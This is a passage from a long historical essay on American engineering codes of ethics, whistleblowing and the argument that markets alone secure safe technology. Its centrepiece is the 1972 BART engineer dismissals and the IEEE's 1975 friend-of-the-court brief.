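# Engineering codes of ethics: disclosure, whistleblowing and the claim that markets secure good outcomes from technology

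## What engineering codes of ethics are, and the claim that markets suffice

An engineering code of ethics is a professional society's written statement of what its members owe the public, their employers and clients, and one another. The first American codes date from 1912. Since the 1970s most have contained a public-safety clause, which requires engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount. Many codes also require engineers to disclose dangers that an employer would rather keep quiet. This history centres on the code that the IEEE, the society of electrical and electronics engineers, adopted in 1974.

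The market assumption is the belief that competition, prices, liability and reputation are enough to make technology turn out well for society. It has serious defenders, including some engineers. If it is true, engineering codes of ethics are unnecessary, because competition already rewards safe and useful technology and eliminates the rest. The history of the codes is in large part a test of this assumption, since if it holds, nobody needs an engineer to follow a code to an employer's detriment.

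### Whom a code binds

Companies also write codes of conduct for their own staff, and can change them at will or enforce them through dismissal. An engineering society's code comes from engineers across many firms, so it can set a standard that no single employer controls. Unlike either kind of code, law applies to people who never agreed to it, and courts and public agencies enforce it.

Engineering codes of ethics differ in whom they address. The IEEE's code covers its own members. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) addresses all engineers, whether or not they are members. The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* covers people who practice, teach or manage software engineering.

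These codes have little force by themselves. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, observed that the societies generally do not enforce them. An engineer who breaks one is unlikely to face expulsion or a formal rebuke, and the most likely penalty is the bad opinion of people who know what happened. Unlike lawyers, engineers are not all legally bound to follow their profession's code. Luegenbiehl and Davis concluded that although the codes are worded like statutes, they work as moral rules that guide conscience and public judgement.

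A code gains legal force when a state licensing board puts its content into the rules for licensed engineers, sometimes with almost the same wording. OSPE, a state society of professional engineers, compares the NSPE code with one board's rule, and both contain a duty to notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". The Illinois Administrative Code's *Standards of Professional Conduct*, amended in July 2025, bind every licensee and impose a similar duty when someone overrules an engineer's professional judgement and the public is in danger. They also forbid licensees to reveal what they learn in professional work without consent, except where the rules authorise or require it. California's rule, as reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, is more explicit about the exception. It allows licensees to disclose confidential information when they discover a hazard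 within their field that may threaten the public.

Rules of this kind reach only a minority of American engineers, since roughly seven or eight in ten work without a licence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* reports that 19.1 percent of workers in architecture and engineering occupations hold a licence, but this is only a rough guide because the group includes architects, surveyors and technicians. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 1,800,740 employed engineers in May 2025. *Squared* (2026), the yearly report of NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, counts 537,991 resident engineering licensees for the same year, which would put the licensed share at 30 percent. But about 174,000 of those licences come from twelve jurisdictions that do not separate residents from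 out-of-state engineers, so some people are counted more than once. Leaving out all twelve gives 20 percent, which must be too low. The licensed share seems to have changed little in half a century. *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023) puts it at 30 percent in 1978.

Engineering licences are rare in software. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only 6.4 percent of workers in computer and mathematical occupations hold a licence of any kind. NCEES counted 29,838 sittings of the professional engineering exam in the year to September 2025, of which 26 were in computer engineering.

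Most unlicensed engineers are not breaking any law. Swenty and Swenty reviewed the licensing laws and rules of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and four territories and found exemptions in every one, from 3 in Arkansas to 26 in Virginia. Thirty-eight states exempt engineers in manufacturing, and 32 exempt those who work for private utilities. Yet in 49 of the 50 states, the law's stated purpose is to protect the public. In *Unlicensed engineers working for licensure exemption organizations*, a 2022 exchange with Hayden, the engineer Stuart Walesh wrote that most states therefore allow people to design airplanes, motor vehicles, fairground rides, gas distribution systems and oil pipelines with no licensed engineer in charge. The NSPE, which has an interest in the matter because it exists to promote licensing, wants the exemptions removed. It argues in *Licensure Exemptions* that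 exempt engineers escape the legal and ethical requirements that licensees must meet. For most engineers, the public-safety clause is a moral commitment that no state agency enforces.

### Disclosure, whistleblowing and dismissal

Suppose an engineer at a boiler manufacturer learns from test data that the relief valve sticks in about one in ten thousand boilers. These are the usual terms for what may happen next.

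- **Disclosure** means telling those affected, or those able to act, about a danger or a limitation in a piece of technical work. She reports the valve to her supervisor.
- **Whistleblowing** is disclosure outside the normal chain of command. It is internal if it stays within the organisation: her supervisor does nothing, and she writes to the board of directors. It is external if it leaves the organisation: she takes the test data to a safety regulator or a newspaper.
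- **Retaliation** is dismissal, demotion or other punishment for having raised a concern. The firm moves her off the project and passes her over for promotion.
- **At-will employment** is the American default rule that an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. The firm lets her go on Monday morning without explanation, and she has a claim only if some statute or court-made exception covers her.

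A code can require an engineer to disclose a danger while at-will employment leaves her at risk of being fired for it. Elden asks in *Should Exempted Engineers in Industry Be Expected to Protect the Public* what legal rights engineers in industry have, licensed or not. If markets do secure good outcomes from technology, that question is much less urgent, because the firm would have its own reasons to fix the problem.

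### The market assumption and its conditions

The strongest form of the assumption that markets suffice does not depend on anyone's good character. Buyers avoid products they know to be bad. Courts make a firm pay for the harm its products do, so the firm counts that harm among its costs. A firm caught hiding a defect loses many customers besides those it injured, and its rivals have a strong incentive to offer those customers something better. Each mechanism can make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, a buyer who knows nothing about valves still benefits from the maker's fear of a lawsuit. On this view, engineers serve the public by serving their employers well, and a separate duty to the public only encourages them to second-guess decisions that the firm is better placed to make.

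Suppose the boiler's valve sticks in one of every ten thousand boilers and each failure does $100,000 of damage. The expected harm is then $10 a boiler, and a better valve costs $2. Buyers who understand the risk will pay $2 to avoid a $10 loss, so a maker who refuses to fit the valve will lose them to one who does. Even if buyers don't understand the risk, a maker who expects to pay for every failure saves $8 a boiler by fitting the better valve.

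Economists expect markets to secure good outcomes from technology only when buyers know what they are buying, the costs fall on the people who make the deal, and there is real competition.

Economists call it *hidden information* when a seller knows of a defect or risk that buyers cannot see. To buyers, the safer boiler then looks like the same boiler at a higher price, so the careful maker loses sales. The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* gives the example of a bridge. Someone without training in structural engineering cannot tell whether it is safe to cross and has to trust the people who designed it and inspect it. Hidden information also weakens liability. If only one victim in ten traces the accident to the valve, the maker expects to pay $1 a boiler in damages, so leaving the defect alone is cheaper than the $2 repair.

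An *external harm* is harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller. A perfectly informed buyer may still choose a cheaper boiler that vents fumes into the flat next door. Where there is no real competition, a dissatisfied buyer has no other seller to turn to, and a bad reputation does the seller little harm.

State legislatures have accepted much of the liability argument. Industrial companies began to press for licensing exemptions in 1940. William Bracken, writing for Florida's engineering board, reports that they argued a licence added nothing to the public's protection as long as the firm took responsibility for its engineers' work and was liable for their negligence. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, defended the exemption and saw no benefit to the public in ending it, though it was willing to reconsider if states made it easier to transfer a licence between them. One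 could accept this argument about licences and still want engineers to follow a code. The argument also doesn't rely on the market alone, since Florida, as Bracken describes it, uses product safety standards alongside liability.

Gas distribution is a hard case for the argument that markets suffice. After a 2018 explosion in Massachusetts that, by Swenty and Swenty's account, killed one person and injured 21, the state ended its licensing exemption for engineering done for gas companies, and the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that all states end the exemption for public utilities. Competition is missing because a household can hardly choose a different gas main, and an explosion can harm people other than the customer. That leaves liability to provide nearly all the market's incentive for safety. One accident cannot show how well liability does this in general, and Swenty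 and Swenty counted exemptions without comparing accident rates in exempt and licensed work.

Sharma (2025), a law professor, makes the most direct recent case about hidden information in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. Sharma argues that the market pushes AI companies to cut corners and build fast, while neither consumers nor regulators can look inside the products to tell good from bad. The leading example is the rush of diagnostic and predictive tools for COVID-19. One review of 731 tools found five that performed adequately in sound studies, and another review of 62 found none fit for clinical use. Hospitals were already using such tools, and the developers of one reported 1,300 screenings a day across sixteen hospitals. The example is strong evidence of hidden information because hospitals are about as expert as customers get in any market. It is weaker evidence about AI in ordinary times,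 because the tools date from 2020 and the buyers were desperate. Sharma adds that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court, and proposes licensing AI engineers as the states license doctors.

### What a code might add

Luegenbiehl and Davis explain how a code could matter even when nobody enforces it. They call it a "contract between professionals". An engineer's manager may want something profitable that would put strangers at risk. Without a code, her objection is only personal, and the firm can replace her with someone who does not share it. If any engineer the firm might hire would also refuse, replacing her gains the firm nothing. The code thus protects engineers who follow it from some effects of competition, above all the pressure to cut corners to save money. Luegenbiehl and Davis grant that the code would have no effect unless engineers in general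 followed it. That is a strong assumption, since most engineers are unlicensed and the societies are reluctant to discipline anyone.

What such a contract would be for is a further matter, and people who argue about codes often have different tasks in mind.

One task of a code of ethics is to reveal hidden dangers. An engineer usually knows about a faulty valve long before any buyer does, and a code that gets her to disclose it gives the market the information it lacks. Luegenbiehl and Davis's reading of "the public" suits this task well. They take the word to mean people who are vulnerable to what engineers do for a client or employer because they lack information, technical knowledge or time to deliberate. Someone who has learned of a danger and can avoid it no longer belongs to the public with respect to that danger.

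Protecting people who are not party to a sale requires more from an engineer than disclosure. A neighbour exposed to fumes may know all about them and still have no say, so someone has to change the design, refuse to approve it, or report the problem to an authority that can stop it. A definition of the public based mainly on ignorance therefore fits her less well than it fits a buyer.

Another task is judging whether a technology's purpose is good. A gambling machine can be safe, honestly described, harmless to bystanders and sold in a competitive market to people who want it. The market has then done everything its defenders promise, but one could still think the machine should not exist. Some codes address this question. Under AAAI's *Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct*, AI professionals should consider whether the results of their work "will meet social needs". The word "welfare"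 in the public-safety clause could also cover such judgments, and *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* interprets it broadly enough to include satisfying human relationships. But engineers' technical training gives them no special authority on what other people ought to want.

A code may do one of these tasks well and nothing for the other two, so the record from 1912 to 2026 should be judged on all three.

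## Early codes, 1912 to 1970: the client, the employer and the public

In 1877, decades before American engineers had any code, Gabriel Leverich, secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), put a resolution on safety to its board. It would have made it unprofessional for engineers to carry on with work after their employers overruled them "in matters involving serious risk to property and life". The board rejected the resolution and declared it "inexpedient" to instruct members in their private professional duties. Hoke (2007), the society's general counsel, writes that the board regarded conduct as a matter of personal honour, so a written rule seemed unnecessary at best and an insult at worst.

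The electrical engineers came closer to adopting such a rule. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE), which later merged with another society to form the IEEE, began work on a code after its president, Schuyler Wheeler, gave an address on engineering honour in 1906. A committee of Wheeler, Charles Steinmetz and Harold Buck brought a draft to the society's convention at Niagara Falls the next year. Rule 11 held operating engineers responsible for dangerous conditions and required them to tell their employers and urge a remedy. It ended: "If the causes of the danger are not removed they should withdraw."

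In *Discussion on "Proposed Code of Ethics"* (Wheeler, McClellan and Stott, 1907), Henry Stott objected. He asked whether any operating engineer in the room would do such a thing, and said that he would not. He argued that an employer might be unable to fix the defect even with all his resources, and that the engineer's duty was then "to stand by the apparatus and his employer" until a remedy was possible.

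### The codes of 1912 and 1914

The code that the AIEE's board adopted in March 1912 has no explicit rule requiring an engineer to withdraw from dangerous work. Article 7, in the text that Luegenbiehl and Davis reprint, requires an engineer to make every effort to remedy dangerous defects and to bring them to the attention of the client or employer. It requires nothing more, even if the employer ignores the warning. Article 22 adds that an engineer in charge should not let non-technical people overrule his judgement on purely engineering grounds, but it gives no instruction for an engineer who has already been overruled. The code retains a duty to withdraw only in article 2, which covers an enterprise that turns out to be of "questionable character".

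The code also called protecting the client's or employer's interests the engineer's "first professional obligation". It considered it improper to publish an employer's data without express permission, and said technical criticism belonged in the engineering societies or the technical press, not the newspapers. An engineer who gave a newspaper her employer's test data on a faulty boiler valve would have broken two articles of the code. An engineer's duties to the public were mostly to spread knowledge of engineering and discourage exaggerated claims, especially those meant to draw people into "unworthy enterprises".

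The 1912 code required disclosure only to the client or employer. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, a history by the ethics campaigner Walter Elden, gives the code too much credit by listing the disclosure of factors that might endanger the public among the matters it dealt with. That wording closely follows the IEEE's code of 1990.

The 1912 code gave clients protections that had no equivalent for passengers and neighbours. An engineer could not take commissions from firms that dealt with his client, and had to declare any financial interest in an invention before agreeing to judge it. These rules address hidden information in the market for engineering advice. A client who cannot judge a generator pays an engineer to do so, and the advice is worth little if the generator's maker is also paying the engineer.

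The civil engineers' code of September 1914 is much shorter and does not mention the public. Its first article requires a member to act for clients as "a faithful agent or trustee" and to take no payment beyond his stated charges. The other five govern relations between engineers. They forbid a member to damage another engineer's reputation falsely or maliciously, take over a job that someone else is about to get, undercut a competitor's fee, review a colleague's work for the same client without his knowledge, or advertise in self-praising language. No article covers confidentiality, danger or being overruled. The code regulated fees, but Hoke thinks its omissions reflect the old belief that public welfare was best left to personal honour. Hoke notes that ASCE adopted an express duty to the public only in 1976.

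### Business influence and the case for loyalty

The historian Edwin Layton gave the best-known explanation of these limits in *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971). Layton argued that engineers wanted the independence of a profession, but most worked for companies, where success usually meant promotion into management. The societies' leading members were therefore often executives or men with close ties to business, who had little reason to want a code that set an engineer's judgement above an employer's. Reformers tried to change this in the 1910s and 1920s but failed.

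The membership of the AIEE's code committee fits this account. *Electrical Engineers' Code of Principles*, a newspaper report of March 1912, lists the president of the Crocker-Wheeler company, the consulting engineer of General Electric and the superintendent of motive power of New York's Interborough Rapid Transit company, along with two independent consultants and an army officer. The superintendent appears as "Henry G. Scott", almost certainly the Stott who had objected in 1907. His objection probably had something to do with the missing sentence.

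Elden goes further in *Oral-History*, tracing a century of weak support for ethical engineers to a New York court ruling that let business members onto the AIEE's board by 1912. He is a partisan witness who, by his own account, lost a job over professional activities his employer disliked.

The 1907 debate also shows that a man's business position did not determine his opinion. The committee that proposed withdrawal included a company president, Wheeler, and General Electric's Steinmetz. Buck told the convention that the committee had deliberately made some rules radical to provoke criticism, so it is less clear how firmly its members meant the proposal. The influence of corporate employers also does not readily explain the civil engineers' code, since three of its six articles restrain competition between engineers and so protected the engineers' own business interest.

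Employers and clients also arguably deserved the loyalty these codes gave them. A client has to show an engineer his plans, costs and failures to get useful advice, and will hold them back if he expects to read about them in a newspaper. An engineer may also be wrong about a danger. Stott argued partly on grounds of safety that when the person who best understands a defective machine leaves, the machine stays in use with less capable people running it. He also told the same meeting that engineers had a duty to report anything wrong.

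This is a good argument for staying while an employer looks for a remedy, but a poor one when the employer could fix the danger and prefers not to. The 1912 code did not distinguish between the two situations. Confidentiality also needs an exception for danger, because otherwise it protects the information that buyers and bystanders lack.

### From many codes to one, 1915 to 1950

Every major American engineering society had a code by 1915, according to Luegenbiehl and Davis, and the mechanical engineers had adopted the AIEE's code with minor changes. Critics soon complained that the codes concentrated on employers and fellow engineers, and that they suited a consultant with many clients better than an employee with one boss. The codes also contradicted one another. The AIEE allowed an engineer to take payment from a third party if everyone concerned agreed, while ASCE forbade it outright.

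In *A Code of Ethics for Engineers* (1922), a joint committee proposed one short code for all the societies. Each society would appoint a standing committee to interpret it and give opinions on questionable conduct. In 1924 the American Association of Engineers, which hoped to enrol engineers of every kind, adopted a code whose first article made duty to the public welfare "paramount to all other obligations". Most American codes adopted the word "paramount" only in the 1970s. The association's code also forbade engineers to dismiss employees for activities in a professional organisation, an early attempt to protect engineers by restricting what their bosses could do. Luegenbiehl and Davis judge that none of these early attempts achieved much.

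Agreement came with the canons of the Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD), a body that coordinated the technical societies. All eight major societies adopted or assented to the canons in 1947, and by 1955 some 82 national, state and local organisations accepted them at least in large part. NSPE later quoted the main provisions in its ethics opinions:

- Canon 4 required "due regard for the safety of life and health" of the public and employees.
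- Canon 8 kept the civil engineers' formula of the faithful agent or trustee.
- Canon 11 required an engineer to guard against dangerous conditions in his own work, and to report those he found elsewhere to whoever was responsible.
- Canon 12 applied when a non-technical superior overruled an engineer's judgement. The engineer had to "present clearly the consequences to be expected".
- Canon 14 forbade disclosure of an employer's business affairs or technical processes without consent.

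The canons gave public safety a place it had not had in the codes of 1912 and 1914. They prescribed no further step for an engineer who had explained the consequences and been overruled, and canon 14 made the obvious next step look like a breach. The AIEE incorporated the canons into its own code in 1950.

### NSPE and its Board of Ethical Review

NSPE approved the ECPD canons in 1946 and supplemented them with 15 rules in 1952 and a longer set, the Rules of Professional Conduct, in 1957, according to its *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*. Rule 9 made duty to the public welfare paramount. Rule 25 forbade engineers to complete, sign or seal unsafe plans. If the client or employer insisted, the engineer had to alert the building authorities and withdraw. This went further than Leverich's resolution and the AIEE's draft, which would have had engineers leave a dangerous job but did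 not require them to report it.

In 1954 the society had also founded a Board of Ethical Review, which examines hypothetical cases and gives guidance on what the code requires (NSPE, 2026). Its opinions show how leading licensed engineers interpreted their duties, but not how engineers behaved.

In a 1961 case, the assembled equipment for an automated mass transit system failed its final tests, and the manager of the engineering department reported this to his superiors. They shipped it anyway to meet the contract, without telling the client. NSPE's board held that the manager's internal protest was not enough. He should exhaust every avenue of appeal within the company, tell his employer what he intended to do, and then inform the client and the responsible authorities. Canon 14 did not prevent this, because canons and rules on public safety took precedence over all others. The board thus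 treated external whistleblowing as a duty more than a decade before the IEEE's code of 1974.

In another 1961 case, a company assigned engineers to redesign a product to a lower quality. NSPE's board told them to point out any safety hazard but not to question the company's decision, since ethics rules should not interfere in "business decisions of the commercial world". This advice rests on the market assumption for quality but not for safety. That distinction does not match the conditions under which markets work. Although the stakes differ, a buyer often cannot see that an appliance will wear out in a year any better than he can see that it might catch fire.

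In July 1964 NSPE replaced the canons and rules with a single code. It required engineers to notify "the proper authority" of any conditions they observed that endangered public safety and health, whether or not they had drawn the plans. A separate section still forbade disclosing confidential information without consent, with no exception for danger. An engineer therefore had to rely on the word "paramount" and on the board's opinions to know which duty took priority.

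In a 1965 case under the new code, engineers at one company believed that machinery designed by another company could kill people near it. The designers disagreed, and the engineers' own managers ordered them to build it. Read literally, the code covered only engineers who complete, sign or seal plans, which these engineers had not done. NSPE's board rejected that narrow reading. It suggested putting an honest disagreement to an impartial body of experts, but held that as long as the engineers thought the machinery unsafe, they must refuse to work on it, even if that led to "the loss of employment". The opinion does not seem to have had a lasting influence, since in NSPE's *Public Welfare*, a case from 1976, the board remarked that it had never before had occasion to interpret the section.

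In a 1967 case considered by NSPE's board, an engineer who thinks consumer goods are getting shoddier campaigns for laws to set minimum standards, and his supervisor, also an engineer, threatens to fire him. The board found that the campaigner had followed the code and the supervisor had violated it. But the board acknowledged that if employers punished engineers for such campaigns, the code "will not rescue them", because it applied to individual engineers and not to companies.

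NSPE was also wary of engineers acting collectively to protect themselves. It added a section on strikes to its code in 1965, and the version it deleted in 2001 barred members from strikes, picket lines and "other collective coercive action". A member might have to give up a job for the public's sake, but the code offered no help and gave members no right to strike alongside colleagues.

### Whether the IEEE's 1974 code was its first

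Accounts differ on when the IEEE's code began. Tang and Nieusma (2015), in *Institutionalizing Ethics*, call the 1974 code the institute's first, while an IEEE timeline starts in 1912 and treats the 1974 code as a revision. The IEEE was formed in 1963, when the AIEE merged with the Institute of Radio Engineers. IEEE Spectrum reports that one of the new body's first acts was to issue "Canons of Ethics of Engineers". The title is nearly identical to that of the ECPD canons, which suggests that the IEEE kept the shared text that the AIEE had adopted in 1950. The 1974 code was therefore the first that the IEEE wrote for itself, but it followed a line of codes going back to 1912. The IEEE itself lost track of some of this history; according to its timeline, its 1975 court brief on engineers' ethical duties was prepared without knowledge of the 1950 revision.

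The 1974 code gave the largest engineering society its own clause on protecting the public and made loyalty to an employer conditional, but little in its concern for the public was new to engineering. Electrical engineers had been required since 1912 to warn their employers about dangerous defects and since 1950 to show "due regard" for the public's safety. NSPE had gone further than either requirement. Luegenbiehl and Davis, who date the code to 1979 and so probably describe a later revision, report that members owe employers and clients only what is consistent with the rest of the code. NSPE's board had reached the same position in 1961, but by interpreting canons that did not state it.

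## The BART dismissals and the IEEE code of 1974

In March 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART), which was building an electric railway around San Francisco, dismissed three engineers who had taken their doubts about its automatic train control to a member of its board. The case came before the IEEE's board in 1974, the year the institute adopted its code. The case led the IEEE to argue in court that an employer breaks its contract when it dismisses an engineer for protecting the public.

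The fullest account is by Stephen Unger, an engineer and computer scientist at Columbia University who advocated for the three men. *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, his 1973 article with later additions, draws on more than forty letters, memos, reports and news stories, but Unger did not interview the participants. Konstantis and Tsakalakis (2024), in *Integrating perspectives from engineering ethics into the study of technology*, fill some of the gaps from newspapers of the time and interviews the participants gave in 1974.

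### What the engineers found

BART was a public agency that California created by statute in 1957. It was publicly funded and governed by twelve directors, four from each of three counties. A consortium of three engineering firms, known as PBTB, directed construction and contracted out the parts. In 1967 Westinghouse won a $26 million contract, by competitive bidding, to design and install automatic control for trains that would run at up to 80 miles an hour between 34 stations.

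Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer in BART's maintenance section, spent ten months with the Westinghouse group responsible for the control system and developed serious doubts about it. He thought nobody was overseeing the work properly, because BART lacked the internal structure to do so and relied on PBTB, which was no better equipped. Starting in April 1969, he raised his concerns with his superiors in five memos. In one report he predicted that the complete system would fail every three and a half hours on average, stopping a train each time.

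Repeated computer failures in simulated tests worried Max Blankenzee, a programmer analyst who worked with Hjortsvang. The tests began on 14 June 1971 and first succeeded on 18 October. Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, monitored the installation and testing of control and communications equipment. He thought that BART and PBTB supervised this work unprofessionally, and that the opening dates BART gave the public were unrealistic.

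All three told their managers, who gave vague spoken acknowledgements and nothing in writing. Blankenzee later told the *Contra Costa Times* that their superiors had advised them to "watch out" or be "labeled as troublemakers".

BART is an imperfect test of the market assumption, because the employer was not a company and had no competing railway to lose passengers to. But its suppliers were private firms with reputations to protect, Westinghouse had won its contract in competition, and BART had its own engineers. Even under these conditions, information stayed hidden. A competitive tender can show which supplier charges the least, but not whether the finished control system will work. If Hjortsvang was right, BART had no good way to find that out afterwards either, except by listening to the employees its managers were ignoring.

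### From the boardroom to dismissal

Towards the end of 1971 the three engineers bypassed their managers and approached Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Unger's sources include a memo from Hjortsvang to Helix dated 18 November. Friedlander reported in *The Case of the Three Engineers vs. BART* that Hjortsvang, in a 1974 interview with the institute's magazine, called the approach a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention.

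An outside consultant, Edward Burfine, reviewed the criticisms and agreed with them. Unger could not establish whether Helix or the engineers had engaged him. The best evidence is Helix's 1974 statement that the engineers had engaged Burfine and that Burfine's support persuaded Helix to look into the matter.

Helix conferred with two other directors and gave a report to the whole board and to top management. The dispute then reached the newspapers. Unger writes that Helix released it, but Helix maintained that the matter became public automatically once it was scheduled for a hearing. According to *Codes of conduct*, a chapter from an online engineering course, Helix had promised the engineers anonymity, and the story appeared two days after they met him. Hjortsvang said publicity was the last thing he wanted, because he thought it would ruin the engineers' chances of getting management to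 listen.

On 24 February 1972 Burfine presented the criticisms at a public board meeting, and PBTB and Westinghouse defended their work. The directors voted ten to two to support management, or eight to two according to one of Unger's sources. Management then worked out who had gone to Helix. On 2 and 3 March it gave each of the three the choice of resigning or being dismissed. They refused to resign, and BART dismissed them without written reasons or a hearing.

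Taking the matter to a director was internal whistleblowing, because Helix sat on the board that governed BART. The engineers also went outside the organisation. According to Helix, they hired Burfine themselves. The day before the public meeting, Bruder also telephoned William Jones, president of the California Society of Professional Engineers (CSPE), to describe the situation and ask for support. BART's management instead accused them of leaking a critical report to the press, which Hjortsvang denied.

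### The crash at Fremont

BART opened its first stretch, from Oakland to Fremont, on 11 September 1972, almost three years late. Three weeks later the control system sent a train the wrong speed command. The train sped up instead of slowing down, overran Fremont station and ran into a sandpile. The crash injured several passengers but killed nobody. Unger, in the encyclopedia entry *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, attributed the wrong command to a short circuit in a transistor, while Friedlander (1975), in *Fixing BART*, blamed a crystal oscillator, though both may be describing the same fault.

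By then CSPE had looked into the engineers' claims and the dismissals, and in June 1972 it sent a report to the state Senate. The legislature's report, issued in November, described several instances of mismanagement. It acknowledged CSPE's report as its starting point but did not mention the three engineers whose warnings had led to both. In January 1973 a panel of three distinguished engineers commissioned by the Senate found the engineering of the train control substandard. One of them, Bernard Oliver, a past president of the IEEE, wrote to Westinghouse that the design "did not enjoy the attention of your top people".

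The crash is weaker support for the engineers than it may seem, because Hjortsvang's most specific forecast was that trains would stop too often, and at Fremont a train failed to stop. The inquiries are better evidence because they examined how BART and its contractors had designed and managed the whole system. They confirmed the general complaint that nobody was checking the work properly. Helix said in 1974 that BART had since made many of the changes the engineers wanted, and that the engineers deserved the credit.

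CSPE's support did not last. In November 1972 some of its officers, including Jones, charged the local chapter that had investigated BART with unethical behaviour under a rule against criticising other engineers. CSPE's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter for protecting the public. But according to Unger, the society withdrew from the affair around the end of that year, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the PBTB firms. The rule came from the older tradition of the civil engineers' 1914 code, and in this case it was nearly used to punish engineers for fulfilling their duty to the public.

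### The friend-of-the-court brief

The three men sued BART for $885,000 in all, alleging breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. They could make the constitutional claim because BART was a government body; an engineer at a private firm could not have made it. At-will employment was an obstacle to the contract claim, since dismissing an at-will employee breaks no obvious promise.

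Unger's article appeared in September 1973 in the newsletter of the IEEE's Committee on Social Implications of Technology (CSIT), a group of members concerned with the ethics and social effects of engineering. On 25 March 1974 the committee passed a resolution by sixteen votes to none. IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* reproduces it. The committee asked the IEEE to create ways of supporting engineers whose ethical conduct had put them in jeopardy. These might include mediation, investigation and publication of the facts, litigation, and public condemnation of unfair employers. The committee also asked the IEEE to intervene immediately for the BART engineers, to help establish a precedent.

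The IEEE's board was more cautious. It commissioned a friend-of-the-court brief, in which someone who is not a party to a case advises the court. The brief kept to general principles and took no position on the facts of the dismissals. Frank Cummings, a lawyer for the IEEE's US activities committee, drafted it with Jill Cummings, and the institute filed it on 9 January 1975.

The brief asked the court for two rulings. One was that evidence about professional ethics was relevant and admissible, so that a jury could hear what engineers owe the public. The other dealt with the contract itself, and its argument ran as follows:

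1. An engineer has an obligation to protect the public's safety.
2. Every engineer's contract of employment therefore includes, as a matter of law, an implied term that the engineer will do so. An implied term is one that a court reads into a contract although neither side wrote it down.
3. An employer who dismisses an engineer for acting on that term breaks the contract.

The argument turned engineers' duty to the public into a right against their employer. As Unger describes it, the brief would have protected anyone dismissed for a *bona fide* effort to meet an ethical obligation to protect public safety. It would have covered unlicensed engineers too, as well as engineers who were wrong about the danger.

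An employer could object that it had never agreed to such a term, and that the court would be letting a private society's ethics rewrite other people's contracts. It might also fear that workers who expected to lose their jobs would claim to have discovered a danger in order to keep them. The brief's requirement of good faith partly answers the second objection, though courts would have to decide which engineers were sincere. The first is harder to dismiss. Courts do read terms into contracts without the parties' consent, but they would have needed a reason to treat engineers' duty to the public as part of their employment contracts, and professional codes were the obvious place to look for one.

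BART dismissed the three engineers before the IEEE's 1974 code existed, yet *Codes of conduct* presents them as having acted on a responsibility in the IEEE's code. Unger instead cites the NSPE code.

### Why the case ended in a settlement

Friedlander reported in October 1974 that the trial was due to begin in Alameda County on the 25th of that month, but the case was still open when the IEEE filed its brief in January. Shortly afterwards BART offered to settle, and the engineers accepted.

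Unger gives a reported settlement total of $75,000, and *Codes of conduct* gives $25,000 a person, which is the same sum if the three shared it equally. The total was about 8 percent of the $885,000 they had claimed. Most of the claim was for damage to their reputations and prospects. Blankenzee alone wanted $500,000 because, he alleged, BART officials had told prospective employers that he was a troublemaker. The settlement was also less than the $85,000 that the three had together claimed for lost pay and the costs of finding new work.

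Accounts of the brief's influence differ mainly because some explain why BART offered a settlement and others why the engineers accepted it. According to Konstantis and Tsakalakis, Frank Kotasek, editor of the CSIT's journal, wrote in 1978 that the brief had put extra pressure on BART to make an offer. Unger focuses more on the engineers' decision, citing financial hardship, uncertainty about the trial, and their false denial to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. *Codes of conduct* also presumes that they settled because this lie had weakened their case.

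Both explanations could be right. The brief may have helped produce an offer, and the engineers may have accepted a small one because they had made false denials. The main evidence for the brief's influence is the timing, which is not strong evidence because BART already had other reasons to avoid a trial. Two state inquiries had criticised the project, and Helix was willing to testify that the dismissals were a punishment.

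Another difficulty is that the engineers falsely told BART's managers that they had not prompted Helix to act. Hjortsvang also told Friedlander that they had never given their reports to the press, and Unger's account supports this denial. Konstantis and Tsakalakis discuss only the denial about the press, so their account is more favorable to the engineers than Unger's. Unger wrote in 1973 that there was no indication of anything improper in the engineers' conduct, but he conceded the lie in his later additions.

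The settlement left the IEEE's argument without a ruling, although Unger reports that lawyers used its legal concepts in later cases.

### Management's side

The case looks less heroic from the point of view of BART's managers. According to Unger, *Divided Loyalties*, a 1980 book by Robert Anderson, Robert Perrucci, Dan Schendel and Leon Trachtman, mainly presents that view. *Codes of conduct* draws on their work as well as Unger's.

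Management had a reasonable case on some points. The three had bypassed their superiors, worked through a sympathetic director, and lied when management asked about it. Some of their complaints were more about organisation than danger. Hjortsvang's main grievance was that BART had no systems engineering group to oversee the controls, and competent managers can disagree about how to organise a project. BART's directors heard both sides in public and voted overwhelmingly for management. The general manager, B. R. Stokes, called the three disloyal, which is understandable if he believed they had leaked an unfair report to the newspapers.

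These points count more against how the engineers behaved once the dispute was in the open than against their decision to go to Helix. Hjortsvang had been writing memos for more than two years by then, and the three had received no written answer. Going to a director was also the most cautious option they had outside the chain of command, and far more cautious than going to a newspaper. Bruder had already politely refused to give information to a *Contra Costa Times* reporter who met him some months before the dismissals. The lie is harder to defend, even though managers had already warned the engineers about making trouble. It had no bearing on whether the trains were safe, but a jury would have had good reason to trust the men less.

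According to Unger, the three took between one and two years to re-establish their careers. Bruder told Friedlander that an engineer "should not have to be either a hero or a martyr" to behave ethically. In 1978 the CSIT gave the three its first award for service in the public interest, a certificate and $750 each.

### What the 1974 code required

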